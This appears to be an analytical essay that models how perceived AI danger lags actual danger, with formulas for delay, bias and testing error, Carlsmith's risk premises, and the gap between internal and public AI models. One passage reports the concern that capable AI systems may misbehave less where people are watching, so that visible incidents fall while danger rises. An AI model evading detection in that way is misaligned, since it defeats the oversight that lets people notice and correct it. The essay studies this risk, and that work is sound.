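# Perceived and actual AI danger in models of how society responds

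## How forecasts make caution depend on perceived danger

A forecast of AI catastrophe estimates how likely advanced AI systems are to cause civilization-scale harm, and by what date. Forecasters have to make assumptions about how people will respond, since governments, companies and voters can test a technology more rigorously, slow it down or ban it. They often assume that people will become more careful as AI becomes more dangerous. Because people can react only to the danger they perceive, forecasts based on this assumption depend on how closely perceived danger tracks actual danger.

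Suppose a forecaster measures danger on a scale where a catastrophe becomes possible at 100, the critical level, and expects danger to rise from zero by ten points a year. The forecaster also writes a rule under which the regulator makes companies publish their safety procedures once danger reaches 20, and pass outside tests before releasing anything once it reaches 60. A rule that sets the level of caution according to the level of danger is called a response function, and the danger level that sets off a response is its trigger threshold. On this forecast, the tests begin in year six, which leaves four years of warning time before danger becomes critical.

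The four years of warning depend on the forecaster's unstated assumption that the regulator knows how much danger there is. If the regulator's estimate is two years old, the tests begin in year eight and the warning time halves to two years. If the estimate is current but a third too low, it does not reach 60 until the true figure is 90, in year nine, which leaves one year. The warning time shrinks in both cases even though nobody has become more reckless or slower to legislate.

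Writing the two quantities separately exposes the assumption. True danger, R(t), is the harm AI systems could cause at time t, whether or not anyone has noticed. Perceived danger, P(t), is the level of danger a decision-maker believes exists at that time; a regulator, a chief executive and a voter will each have their own. The perception gap is R(t) − P(t), positive when the decision-maker underestimates the danger and negative when the decision-maker overestimates it. If C(t) stands for caution and f for the response function, the rule people can actually follow is

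C(t) = f(P(t)).

A forecaster who instead writes caution as a function of actual danger, C(t) = f(R(t)), assumes that the perception gap is zero at every date. To drop that assumption, the forecaster has to add one equation to the model, an observation equation that gives perceived danger P in terms of R, usually with some delay or error.

Modelers of firms and economies met this problem decades ago. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, argued that models simulating organizations through feedback loops already portray bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for decisions by people with limited information and limited ability to process it. In Morecroft's market growth model, the decision rules use little information and process it by rules of thumb. Modelers could reasonably simulate an AI regulator the same way.

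Response functions also exist outside models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes rules that tighten in steps. He thinks disclosure requirements suited 2023 and 2024, when the risks were still vague, but he now wants mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk, with government power to block a release. He expects that harsher measures may follow if AI comes to resemble weapons material more than aircraft. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a similar structure in developers' own frontier safety policies, which pair tests for dangerous capabilities with tiers of safety measures planned in advance. A 2024 proposal from the think tank Carnegie Endowment concerns "tripwires", capabilities dangerous enough to trigger strong and possibly costly protections. However, a company can act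 only on test results, which can differ from a system's actual capabilities.

### From capability to action

Several things have to happen between a system becoming dangerous and anyone restraining it:

capability → evidence → publication → belief → action

Someone has to run a test or witness an incident that reveals the capability. Whoever holds that evidence has to pass it on to a decision-maker, who has to understand it and revise a belief. Together, these steps make up perception, which produces P from R. The response function is the step from belief to action.

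Nobody has an agreed way to measure the danger from AI. Nuclear engineers have had a method since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, put a probability on each and combined them. That works when engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings do not allow such a list. They also note that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments from the Seoul AI summit all recommend risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined. A regulator could therefore receive careful assessments from two developers and have no common scale for comparing them. For now, R(t) is also only a quantity in a model, so nobody can measure the perception gap directly.

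The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty is valuable because, without it, a model might be dangerous while regulators had no meaningful access to it or knowledge of it.

Belief can lag even when the evidence is public. Researchers had documented for years that AI capability rises predictably with computing power. Yet Amodei recalls that AI seemed about as important as a new consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who looked only at what the systems could do at the time.

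### Where the assumption sits in Carlsmith's argument

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) makes one of the most explicit arguments for AI catastrophe. It has six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would let them do. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

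| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
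| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the 1% as an overall judgment, but multiplying their separate answers produces about 0.2%. Carlsmith was not confident in the 5% estimate, which ranged from roughly 1% to 40% with plausible low and high inputs. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised it to more than 10%.

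Premise 5 depends on society noticing failures and correcting them. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that a system is seeking power and preventing it from getting any. Premise 4 depends on the same ability at an earlier stage. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", meaning misbehavior by weaker systems that people catch and correct, so damage on the scale of a trillion dollars would require people to have responded inadequately to them. Carlsmith also brings perception into premise 3, adding in parentheses that the dangerous systems may be attractive to deploy even if decision-makers do not know what those systems would do.

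Carlsmith gives a single probability for people both noticing the danger and stopping it. Splitting that number gives a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on noticing. The 40% chance of disempowerment in premise 5 leaves a 60% chance of escape. Suppose escape always comes through correction, with an 80% chance that people notice in time and a 75% chance that they then stop the system. If the chance of noticing falls to 50% and nothing else changes, the probability of premise 5 rises to 62.5% and the total rises from about 5% to 8%. With perfect noticing, the total falls to about 3%. The 80% and 75% are invented, and the calculation holds premise 4 fixed, which probably understates the effect, since people who notice less will also miss more warning shots.

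The superforecasters' answers suggest that premises 4 and 5 are the ones to argue about. Replacing Carlsmith's figures for those two premises with theirs lowers his total from 5% to about 0.25%. Replacing only his figures for the first three premises would double the 5%. The superforecasters' low figure for premise 5 could come from greater confidence that society would see the danger, but it could equally come from doubt that AI systems would be strong enough to disempower everyone.

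Carlsmith also suggests that danger may become harder to notice as it grows. A more capable system can better predict which misbehavior people would catch, so it has reason to misbehave less where people are looking. Visible incidents could then become rarer while the danger grew, and people might conclude that the earlier problems had been fixed. P would fall while R rose. Aircraft and reactors do not adjust their failures to avoid detection in this way. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, is more hopeful. He thinks that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith grants that detection methods can improve too, but does not settle the main question of whether they will improve faster than the systems' ability to evade them.

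### Failing to see and failing to act

People can also see a danger and do nothing about it. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior officials were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem has kept growing. A model should represent this failure to act in f, the response function, and reserve the observation equation for failures to see the danger.

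In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given AI development is, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its surfaces. Risk evaluation is the flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability not to step forward until someone has cleared the slime.

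When a government rushes to build superintelligence, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether it disbelieves the risk or fears its rival. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay written while at Anthropic, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build it. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that believes these figures and expects its rival to hold back has good reason to hold back too. If it expects the rival to rush, it may well rush too, despite knowing the risk. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever its rival does. Better information about AI would change the policy of the government that disbelieves the risk, but would do little to change the policy of the one that expects its rival to rush.

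In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice" that many policymakers have embraced since 2022, in which they remove safeguards that might slow their own side down because they fear that China or the United States will dominate AI.

Writers who worry about society's response disagree over which failure to expect. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI extinction risk, predicts that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might produce a minimal response or one that backfires, citing COVID as a comparison. The 2026 forum post *Warning shots* attributes the problem to perception, arguing that people care but are not paying attention or do not understand the situation. Correcting people's perception would solve most of the problem if the forum post is right, but little of it if the COVID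 comparison is right. Another post, *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, adds that, apart from perception, the response depends on whether a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates is ready when the warning comes.

Real delays tend to combine slowness to recognize danger with slowness to act on it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policymakers were becoming more willing to act but that their early actions were "at least a year out of step with AI's rapid progress". This is one developer's judgment, from an essay that promoted Anthropic's own legislative proposal, and Amodei does not explain the estimate. Amodei attributed part of the lag to people who had seen AI as mundane and part to legislatures, since Congress can take several years to pass anything. An information delay is the time between a change in true danger and the matching change in perceived danger. A modeler who entered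 the whole year as an information delay and then added a separate lag for legislation would count the slowness of Congress twice.

### When perceived danger is too high

Overestimating danger (P above R) is also a perception gap. As a historical example, Carlsmith suggests that high-profile nuclear accidents contributed to "plausibly net-harmful" cuts in nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere.

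A government that underestimates a dangerous AI system may be unable to correct its mistake, because a system that has gained power is harder to stop. A government that overestimates the danger can, in principle, relax its rules later, but it loses benefits in the meantime, and how much it loses depends on how wrong it was. Carlsmith estimates that delaying superintelligence is worthwhile if each year of delay cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, given the deaths and other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might have prevented in that year. If the total risk were 1%, a ten-year pause could reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points a year on average, which is the bottom of that range. Someone who believed the risk was 20% would think the same pause well worth it. Carlsmith also worries that badly judged restraint could provoke a backlash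 without improving safety.

Overestimates may also be harder to discover. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, imagines one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who knows it too but never reports anything below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Exaggerated estimates of rare disasters could therefore survive any realistic check of track records. The essay also raises the suspicion that such estimates do run high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, but the thought experiment doesn't show this. Its practical objection is that policies such as restricting the open release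 of AI models impose a definite burden on the people and companies who would have used the models, for the sake of a risk that nobody can yet measure.

A decision-maker can be too cautious about some risks and not cautious enough about others. Amodei reports that when Anthropic set its safety requirements in advance, rules that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while the requirements missed some of the largest risks.

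## The mathematics of observing risk late and imperfectly

The simplest observation equation gives the decision-maker an accurate picture that is out of date. If news of any change in danger takes L months to reach a regulator, then

P(t) = R(t − L).

Perceived danger follows the same curve as true danger, L months behind, so the regulator loses L months of warning time.

How much danger the regulator overlooks during those months depends on how fast danger is growing. Suppose R grows exponentially at rate g, so that R(t) = R(0)e^(gt) and danger doubles every T = ln 2/g months. Dividing perceived danger by true danger gives

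P/R = e^(−gL) = 2^(−L/T).

If danger doubles every 4 months, the growth rate g is about 0.173 per month. Danger then doubles one and a half times during a 6-month lag, so the regulator sees about 35% of the true danger. With a 12-month lag, the regulator would see 12.5%.

Nobody has measured how fast danger doubles, but four months is close to one measured trend in capability. The nonprofit METR estimates each AI model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the longest horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when it counted only models since 2023. Danger could grow faster or slower than time horizons.

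### Gradual updating

People usually revise their beliefs a little at a time. A modeler can represent this with

dP/dt = (R − P)/τ,

where dP/dt is the speed at which perceived danger changes and τ (tau) is the adjustment time. The wider the gap, the faster the decision-maker closes it. If danger jumped once and then stayed put, perceived danger would cover 63% of the jump after τ months and 95% after 3τ.

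John Sterman's *Expectation Formation in Behavioral Simulation Models* (1986) argues that real organizations behave like this because measuring something and circulating the results takes time, and because raw data are noisy, so it makes sense to average them. From 1947 to 1986, for example, the month-to-month standard deviation of US inflation was 111% of its mean. Sterman adds that some people will not act on a trend until it has become conventional wisdom. Managers who built their careers in the high-growth 1950s and 1960s might go on forecasting high growth until they retire, in which case τ would be measured in decades.

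When danger grows exponentially, perceived danger never catches up, but the ratio between the two settles at a constant. To find it, suppose P = cR for some fixed c. Since R grows at rate g, the left side of the equation is cgR. The right side is (R − cR)/τ. Setting them equal and cancelling R gives cgτ = 1 − c, so

P/R = c = 1/(1 + gτ).

Sterman's appendix gives the same result. Any other starting belief converges to this ratio, because the difference between P and cR shrinks by a factor of e every τ months. To express the shortfall as a delay, find the D for which P(t) = R(t − D). That requires e^(−gD) = 1/(1 + gτ), so

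D = ln(1 + gτ)/g.

With danger doubling every 4 months and τ = 6 months, gτ is 1.04. The regulator sees 49% of the true danger, which is the level from 4.1 months earlier. This error is smaller than under a fixed 6-month lag because some of the newest information reaches the regulator at once. Under steady linear growth, such as the ten points a year in the earlier example, the delay would settle at exactly τ.

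### Bias, ceilings and withheld evidence

A decision-maker can be up to date and still misjudge the size of the danger. A proportional bias multiplies the truth by a constant m:

P = mR.

If perceived danger is m times actual danger, it crosses each threshold log₂(1/m) doublings late, so m = 1/2 gives a delay of one doubling. If m is above 1, the decision-maker overestimates the danger, and perceived danger crosses each threshold early.

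METR's horizons may contain an error of this kind, since they depend on estimates of how long people take to do each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis and found that a plausible systematic error in those estimates would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at the four-month doubling time. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every variation, as it should under a proportional bias, because multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its growth rate. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, in which case the growth rate could be wrong too.

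Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that m is far above 1 for the popular charts. By his figures, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own research work, both at an 80% success rate. Someone who took the charts as a guide to real-world ability would overestimate the horizon by about five doublings.

A measuring instrument with a ceiling K produces a different error:

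P = min(R, K).

The instrument is accurate until danger reaches K, then stays at K. From that point the delay grows by a month every month, and if the trigger threshold is above K, the alarm never sounds. An observer who forgets the ceiling will think danger is leveling off, when the reading shows only that danger is at least K. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a similar warning, added in May 2026, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

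In practice, an instrument tends to become imprecise before it stops working. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

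Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model what happens when tests become sparse in this way. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can reveal, and take the most severe danger revealed so far as the estimate. They assume no false positives, so the estimate never exceeds the actual danger. If the tests reveal dangers at a constant rate q per unit of severity, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than s units is e^(−qs), and the average shortfall approaches 1/q.

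In their illustration, severity runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. When tests cover the whole range evenly, the weaker of two test suites has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If testing becomes sparse above 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, the weaker suite misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is in the sparse region, both suites miss it more than 80% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show that a regulator needs good tests for some distance above the threshold, since a harder test may still catch a system that the tests at the threshold missed. If all the tests are above the threshold, however, the regulator has little idea how close systems are to the threshold until they cross it.

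Selective publication can bias the public's view even when every test is accurate on average. Suppose a company tests a system many times, and the readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one doubling. If the company publishes only the lower half of its readings, the published average is 0.8 doublings too low, the same as a bias of m = 0.58. Running more tests would not reduce this bias, because the company would filter them in the same way. If only the upper half leaked, the public would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 1.7.

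METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of filtered evidence. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Because redactions made for that reason could hide either alarming or reassuring details, their effect on perceived danger is unclear. METR's public record of time horizons is also incomplete, since METR lacks the staff to test every model and publishes estimates only for models that are already public. A model of perceived danger can treat late publication as a lag and permanent omission as a possible source of bias.

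### Which errors cost months and which cost doublings

A fixed lag puts the observer L months behind, however fast danger grows. A proportional bias always puts the observer the same number of doublings behind, and so does selective publication in the example above. With gradual updating, faster growth shortens the delay in months but lengthens it in doublings. The table gives the share of true danger that the observer sees, followed by the delay.

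| Danger doubles every | Fixed lag, L = 6 months | Gradual updating, τ = 6 months | Bias, m = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 71%; 6 months (0.5 doublings) | 74%; 5.2 months (0.4 doublings) | 50%; 12 months (1 doubling) |
| 4 months | 35%; 6 months (1.5 doublings) | 49%; 4.1 months (1.0 doublings) | 50%; 4 months (1 doubling) |
| 2 months | 13%; 6 months (3 doublings) | 32%; 3.2 months (1.6 doublings) | 50%; 2 months (1 doubling) |

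Suppose a regulator sets the trigger three doublings below the critical level. With perfect information, this gives 36 months of warning if danger doubles every year, 12 months if it doubles every four months and 6 months if it doubles every two. A 6-month lag removes a sixth, half and all of the warning, respectively. A bias of one half, where the regulator perceives half the actual danger, delays the trigger by one doubling and so removes a third of the warning in every case. If AI progress is speeding up, faster reporting becomes more valuable relative to better calibration.

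A ceiling fits neither description, because its cost keeps growing until someone builds a better instrument.

Counting in doublings assumes that each doubling is a comparable step, which is doubtful for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. The formulas still work for any R a modeler defines, but they cannot establish that real danger grows exponentially on that scale.

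### False alarms and missed alarms

All the errors so far push perceived danger in a predictable direction. Random error can push it either way. Because danger is growing by multiples, it is convenient to put the error on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ P = log₂ R + ε,

where ε is a random number, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, measured in doublings. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of readings fall between half and twice the true value. That is realistic for a test near its ceiling. The interval Cotra reports for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings from end to end, which corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.9, though the interval is lopsided.

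Now add a trigger threshold. If true danger is one doubling below it, a reading sets off a false alarm when ε exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. If the regulator takes four independent readings and acts when any of them crosses the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With danger one doubling above the threshold, the same rule almost never misses it. Other rules strike the balance differently:

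| The regulator acts when | False alarm, danger one doubling below the threshold | Missed alarm, danger one doubling above it |
|---|---|---|
| A single reading crosses | 16% | 16% |
| Any of four readings crosses | 50% | 0.06% |
| The average of four crosses | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All four cross | 0.06% | 50% |

Averaging reduces both errors, but it takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. If a regulator averages the last four monthly readings, those readings are a month and a half old on average, so the estimate is more precise but lags. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. It proposes a threshold for a company whose models are improving at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, which counts as crossed only if the measurements are at least three months apart. Measurement error distorts a growth rate less over a longer interval,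 but a sudden acceleration could go unconfirmed for three months.

Averaging also works less well when the readings share a flaw. If half of each reading's variance comes from a common source, such as a poorly designed set of tasks, the false-alarm rate for the average of the four is 10% instead of 2.3%. Better tests may then help more than repeating the same ones. When METR went from 14 to 31 tasks longer than eight hours, the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

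A regulator who acts on the first alarm will often act early. Suppose danger doubles every four months and the regulator takes one independent reading a month, with σ = 1. There is a 79% chance that at least one reading crosses the threshold before true danger does, and about half the time the first alarm comes three or more months early. Random error can therefore cancel part of a lag, but it also makes the regulator respond many times before true danger reaches the threshold.

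Lowering the trigger also gives more time to respond, and some developers do this on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to run "early warning evaluations" and to adjust its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. The assessment criticizes the company for never saying how large the buffer is. By the lag formula, offsetting a 6-month lag requires a buffer of at least 1.5 doublings if danger doubles every four months, or at least 3 if it doubles every two months. The buffer would have to be larger still to leave time to act after the alarm.

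Where to set the trigger depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a real danger causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F, a regulator minimizing expected loss should act once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. People will disagree about the ratio of M to F. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders would rather risk unnecessarily burdensome audits, while others would rather risk dangerous systems escaping scrutiny. Two regulators with the same information could therefore reasonably act months apart.

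### How a rational observer updates

Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, a regulator might think a system is either one doubling above the threshold or one doubling below it. A single reading has an 84% chance of triggering an alarm if the system is above the threshold and a 16% chance if it is below, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 5.3.

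A regulator who starts at 50% reaches 84% after one alarm. A sceptic who starts at 1% reaches 5% after one alarm, 22% after two, 60% after three and 89% after four. If every monthly reading raises an alarm, the sceptic is three months behind, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Someone who starts at one in 10,000 needs six alarms to pass 50%, and someone who starts at zero will never be persuaded. More frequent testing shortens the delay. The delay also depends on how harmful mistakes would be, because that affects how sure someone must be before acting. A sceptic willing to act at 10% will act after the second alarm.

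People tend to update less than Bayes' rule indicates. Sterman cites experiments in which each observation moved people's beliefs only one-fifth to one-half as much as the rule indicates. If that reduction applies to the logarithm of the odds, the sceptic who started at 1% would need between 6 and 14 alarms to pass 50%, instead of 3.

A rational observer also corrects for known delays. A regulator with six-month-old data on a danger that doubles every four months can multiply the old figure by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, to get the current one. In general, the multiplier is e^(gL) for a fixed lag and (1 + gτ) for gradual updating. Sterman used the second formula to represent energy forecasters who knew their data were old, and the Business Simulation Library's *TrendBasedForecast* builds the same correction into current modeling software. Forecasters who include a lag should therefore state whether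 decision-makers correct for it, because a perfect correction removes the lag's effect while growth stays steady.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of g. A regulator who assumed METR's older seven-month doubling time when danger was doubling every four months would raise the 35% in the fixed-lag example to only 64%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports one such change in growth rate, though METR was unsure of the cause. Sterman's model of how people perceive growth suggests that they will be slow to notice an acceleration. In the model, people compare the recent level of a quantity with its average over some past period, and then take more time to accept the trend. The perceived growth rate is right in the long run, but after an acceleration it rises only gradually to the new rate, so the correction is too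 small while the gap is widening.

Sterman tested this model on a survey of economists' inflation forecasts that began in 1946. The economists underpredicted inflation as it accelerated in the 1960s and 1970s and missed its turning points. The model reproduced these errors, but its forecasts were higher than the economists' and closer to actual inflation. When Sterman assumed that the economists gave 20% weight to an "anchor" of zero inflation, the model's average error in matching their forecasts fell by 29%. An AI regulator who underestimated growth by 20% in the same way would estimate danger at 81% of its true level in the fixed-lag example. The same slowness can produce overestimates when growth falls. In 1974, forecasters expected the United States to use nearly 130 quadrillion BTUs of energy in 1985, but it used less than 74. These two cases suggest that expertise does not remove the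 delay, although Sterman acknowledges that a good fit does not prove that forecasters were extrapolating past trends.

### Misperceiving delays

People can also mishandle a delay even when they have all the information. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 49 people, including MIT students, economists and several company presidents, to manage investment in a simulated economy. Each had to order enough capital equipment to meet demand, knowing that orders took time to arrive. The screen showed every variable, including orders already on the way. After a few turns, demand from the consumer sector rose from 450 to 500 units and stayed there.

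The best possible strategy restored balance within five turns. Most participants saw a shortage, ordered more equipment, saw that the shortage remained and ordered again. When the orders arrived, they had far too much capacity, so they stopped ordering until they had too little. The average score, which measured the mismatch between supply and demand, was 31 times the optimal score. Only four people had regained balance by the end. Sterman fitted a decision rule to each person's choices and, for 27 of the 49, found no significant sign that they had taken the orders in transit into account.

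These participants knew the current state of the economy exactly, so in an AI model their mistake would belong in the response function rather than the observation equation. A regulator could make a similar mistake by repeatedly tightening rules before the first set has taken effect, then abandoning them all when the costs arrive together. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that telling officials about an information delay is enough to make them correct for it, although it did not test this directly.

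Practice may help people allow for delays. Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly with repetition in the beer game, a simulated supply chain with similar delays. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, reported less encouraging results from a simulated market for a new product. Sterman thinks people can learn to allow for a delay when feedback is fast and obvious, and compares this to drinkers learning that alcohol takes time to work. An official who waits several years to see an AI rule's effects may leave the job before getting a second try.

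## Capabilities used inside AI companies before the public sees them

Outsiders often perceive danger late because the companies that build AI systems use them first. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Before the public sees it, such a system may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch the training runs that produce other models.

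A newly trained model is rarely ready for customers. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says engineers need weeks to train the model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on important tasks. In the meantime, the company can use it for AI research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the head of OpenAI's coding product Codex, who called the company's Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said the team had brought some plans forward by about six months.

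A company's staff usually get access to a new system first, followed by selected partners and outside evaluators, sometimes including government testers, and then the public. Kwon and Casper point out that a released system produces evidence the company does not control, such as user reports, independent research and press coverage. With an internal system, outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that if companies test internal systems less thoroughly than released ones, the companies themselves may discover safety problems only after something has gone wrong.

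The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal system and the best system the public can use. It can cause a perception gap, but the two gaps are not the same size. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes harms that an internal model could cause, on its own or through misuse by a malicious employee: sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse, and theft of the model. However, criminals outside the company cannot use an unreleased model unless someone steals it. The model therefore adds to true danger, but usually less than it would if it were public.

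### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented case. According to the system card, the report on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model, early signs in training suggested it would be very capable. Before releasing it widely to staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's internal systems, the first time it had done this for a model. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

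The public learned of the model through an accidental data leak. Nolan (2026) reported the leak on 26 March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, adding that some customers were already testing the model. The leaked material, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, included a draft blog post that named the model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June. At the launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed and was an upgrade for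 the partners.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Days since internal use began | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic staff begin using Mythos Preview |
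| 26 March | 30 | Press reports the leak; some customers already have access |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model, publishes the system card and gives access to selected partners |
| 9 June | 105 | The public gets Fable 5; partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | 108 | Anthropic suspends both models |
| 1 July | 127 | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic has since released newer versions. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* (2026) covers the release of Fable 5.2 in the week of 12 November, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model's restricted counterpart.

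The public learned after 30 days that Mythos Preview existed, got detailed evidence about it after 42 days, and could use a comparable model after 105 days. Until the system card came out, the most capable model discussed in the company's latest public risk report was Claude Opus 4.6.

The release of Fable 5 only partly closed the gap. At launch, Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Most users therefore could not see what Fable 5 could do in the most dangerous areas, though they got the full model for ordinary work, since more than 95% of sessions involved no handover. A new gap may also have opened. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, when Fable 5 was still suspended.

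### How large the gap is

The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. It does not explain how it reached that figure. Its one dated example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later.

Other cases vary widely. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its release. For GPT-5, they cite three weeks of testing by outside evaluators, but OpenAI's own staff may have had the model longer. Mythos Preview took three and a half months to reach the public as Fable 5. Two months is plausible as a typical figure, but four cases, each measured from a different starting point, cannot establish an average or a trend.

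These figures also measure only time, and the amount of progress made in the same number of months can vary widely. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases, so the public probably missed more during the model's first six weeks than it would have with an ordinary model.

The table applies the lag formula from the previous section to the institute's two-month estimate and to the three and a half months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Each entry compares the capabilities of the best internal and public systems.

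| Capability doubles every | Public 2 months behind | Public 3.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 11.3 times |

The first two rows are close to METR's older and newer trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the other two are hypothetical. To keep the capability gap from growing, companies would have to shorten the delay in proportion to the doubling time. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a two-month delay would have to shrink to one.

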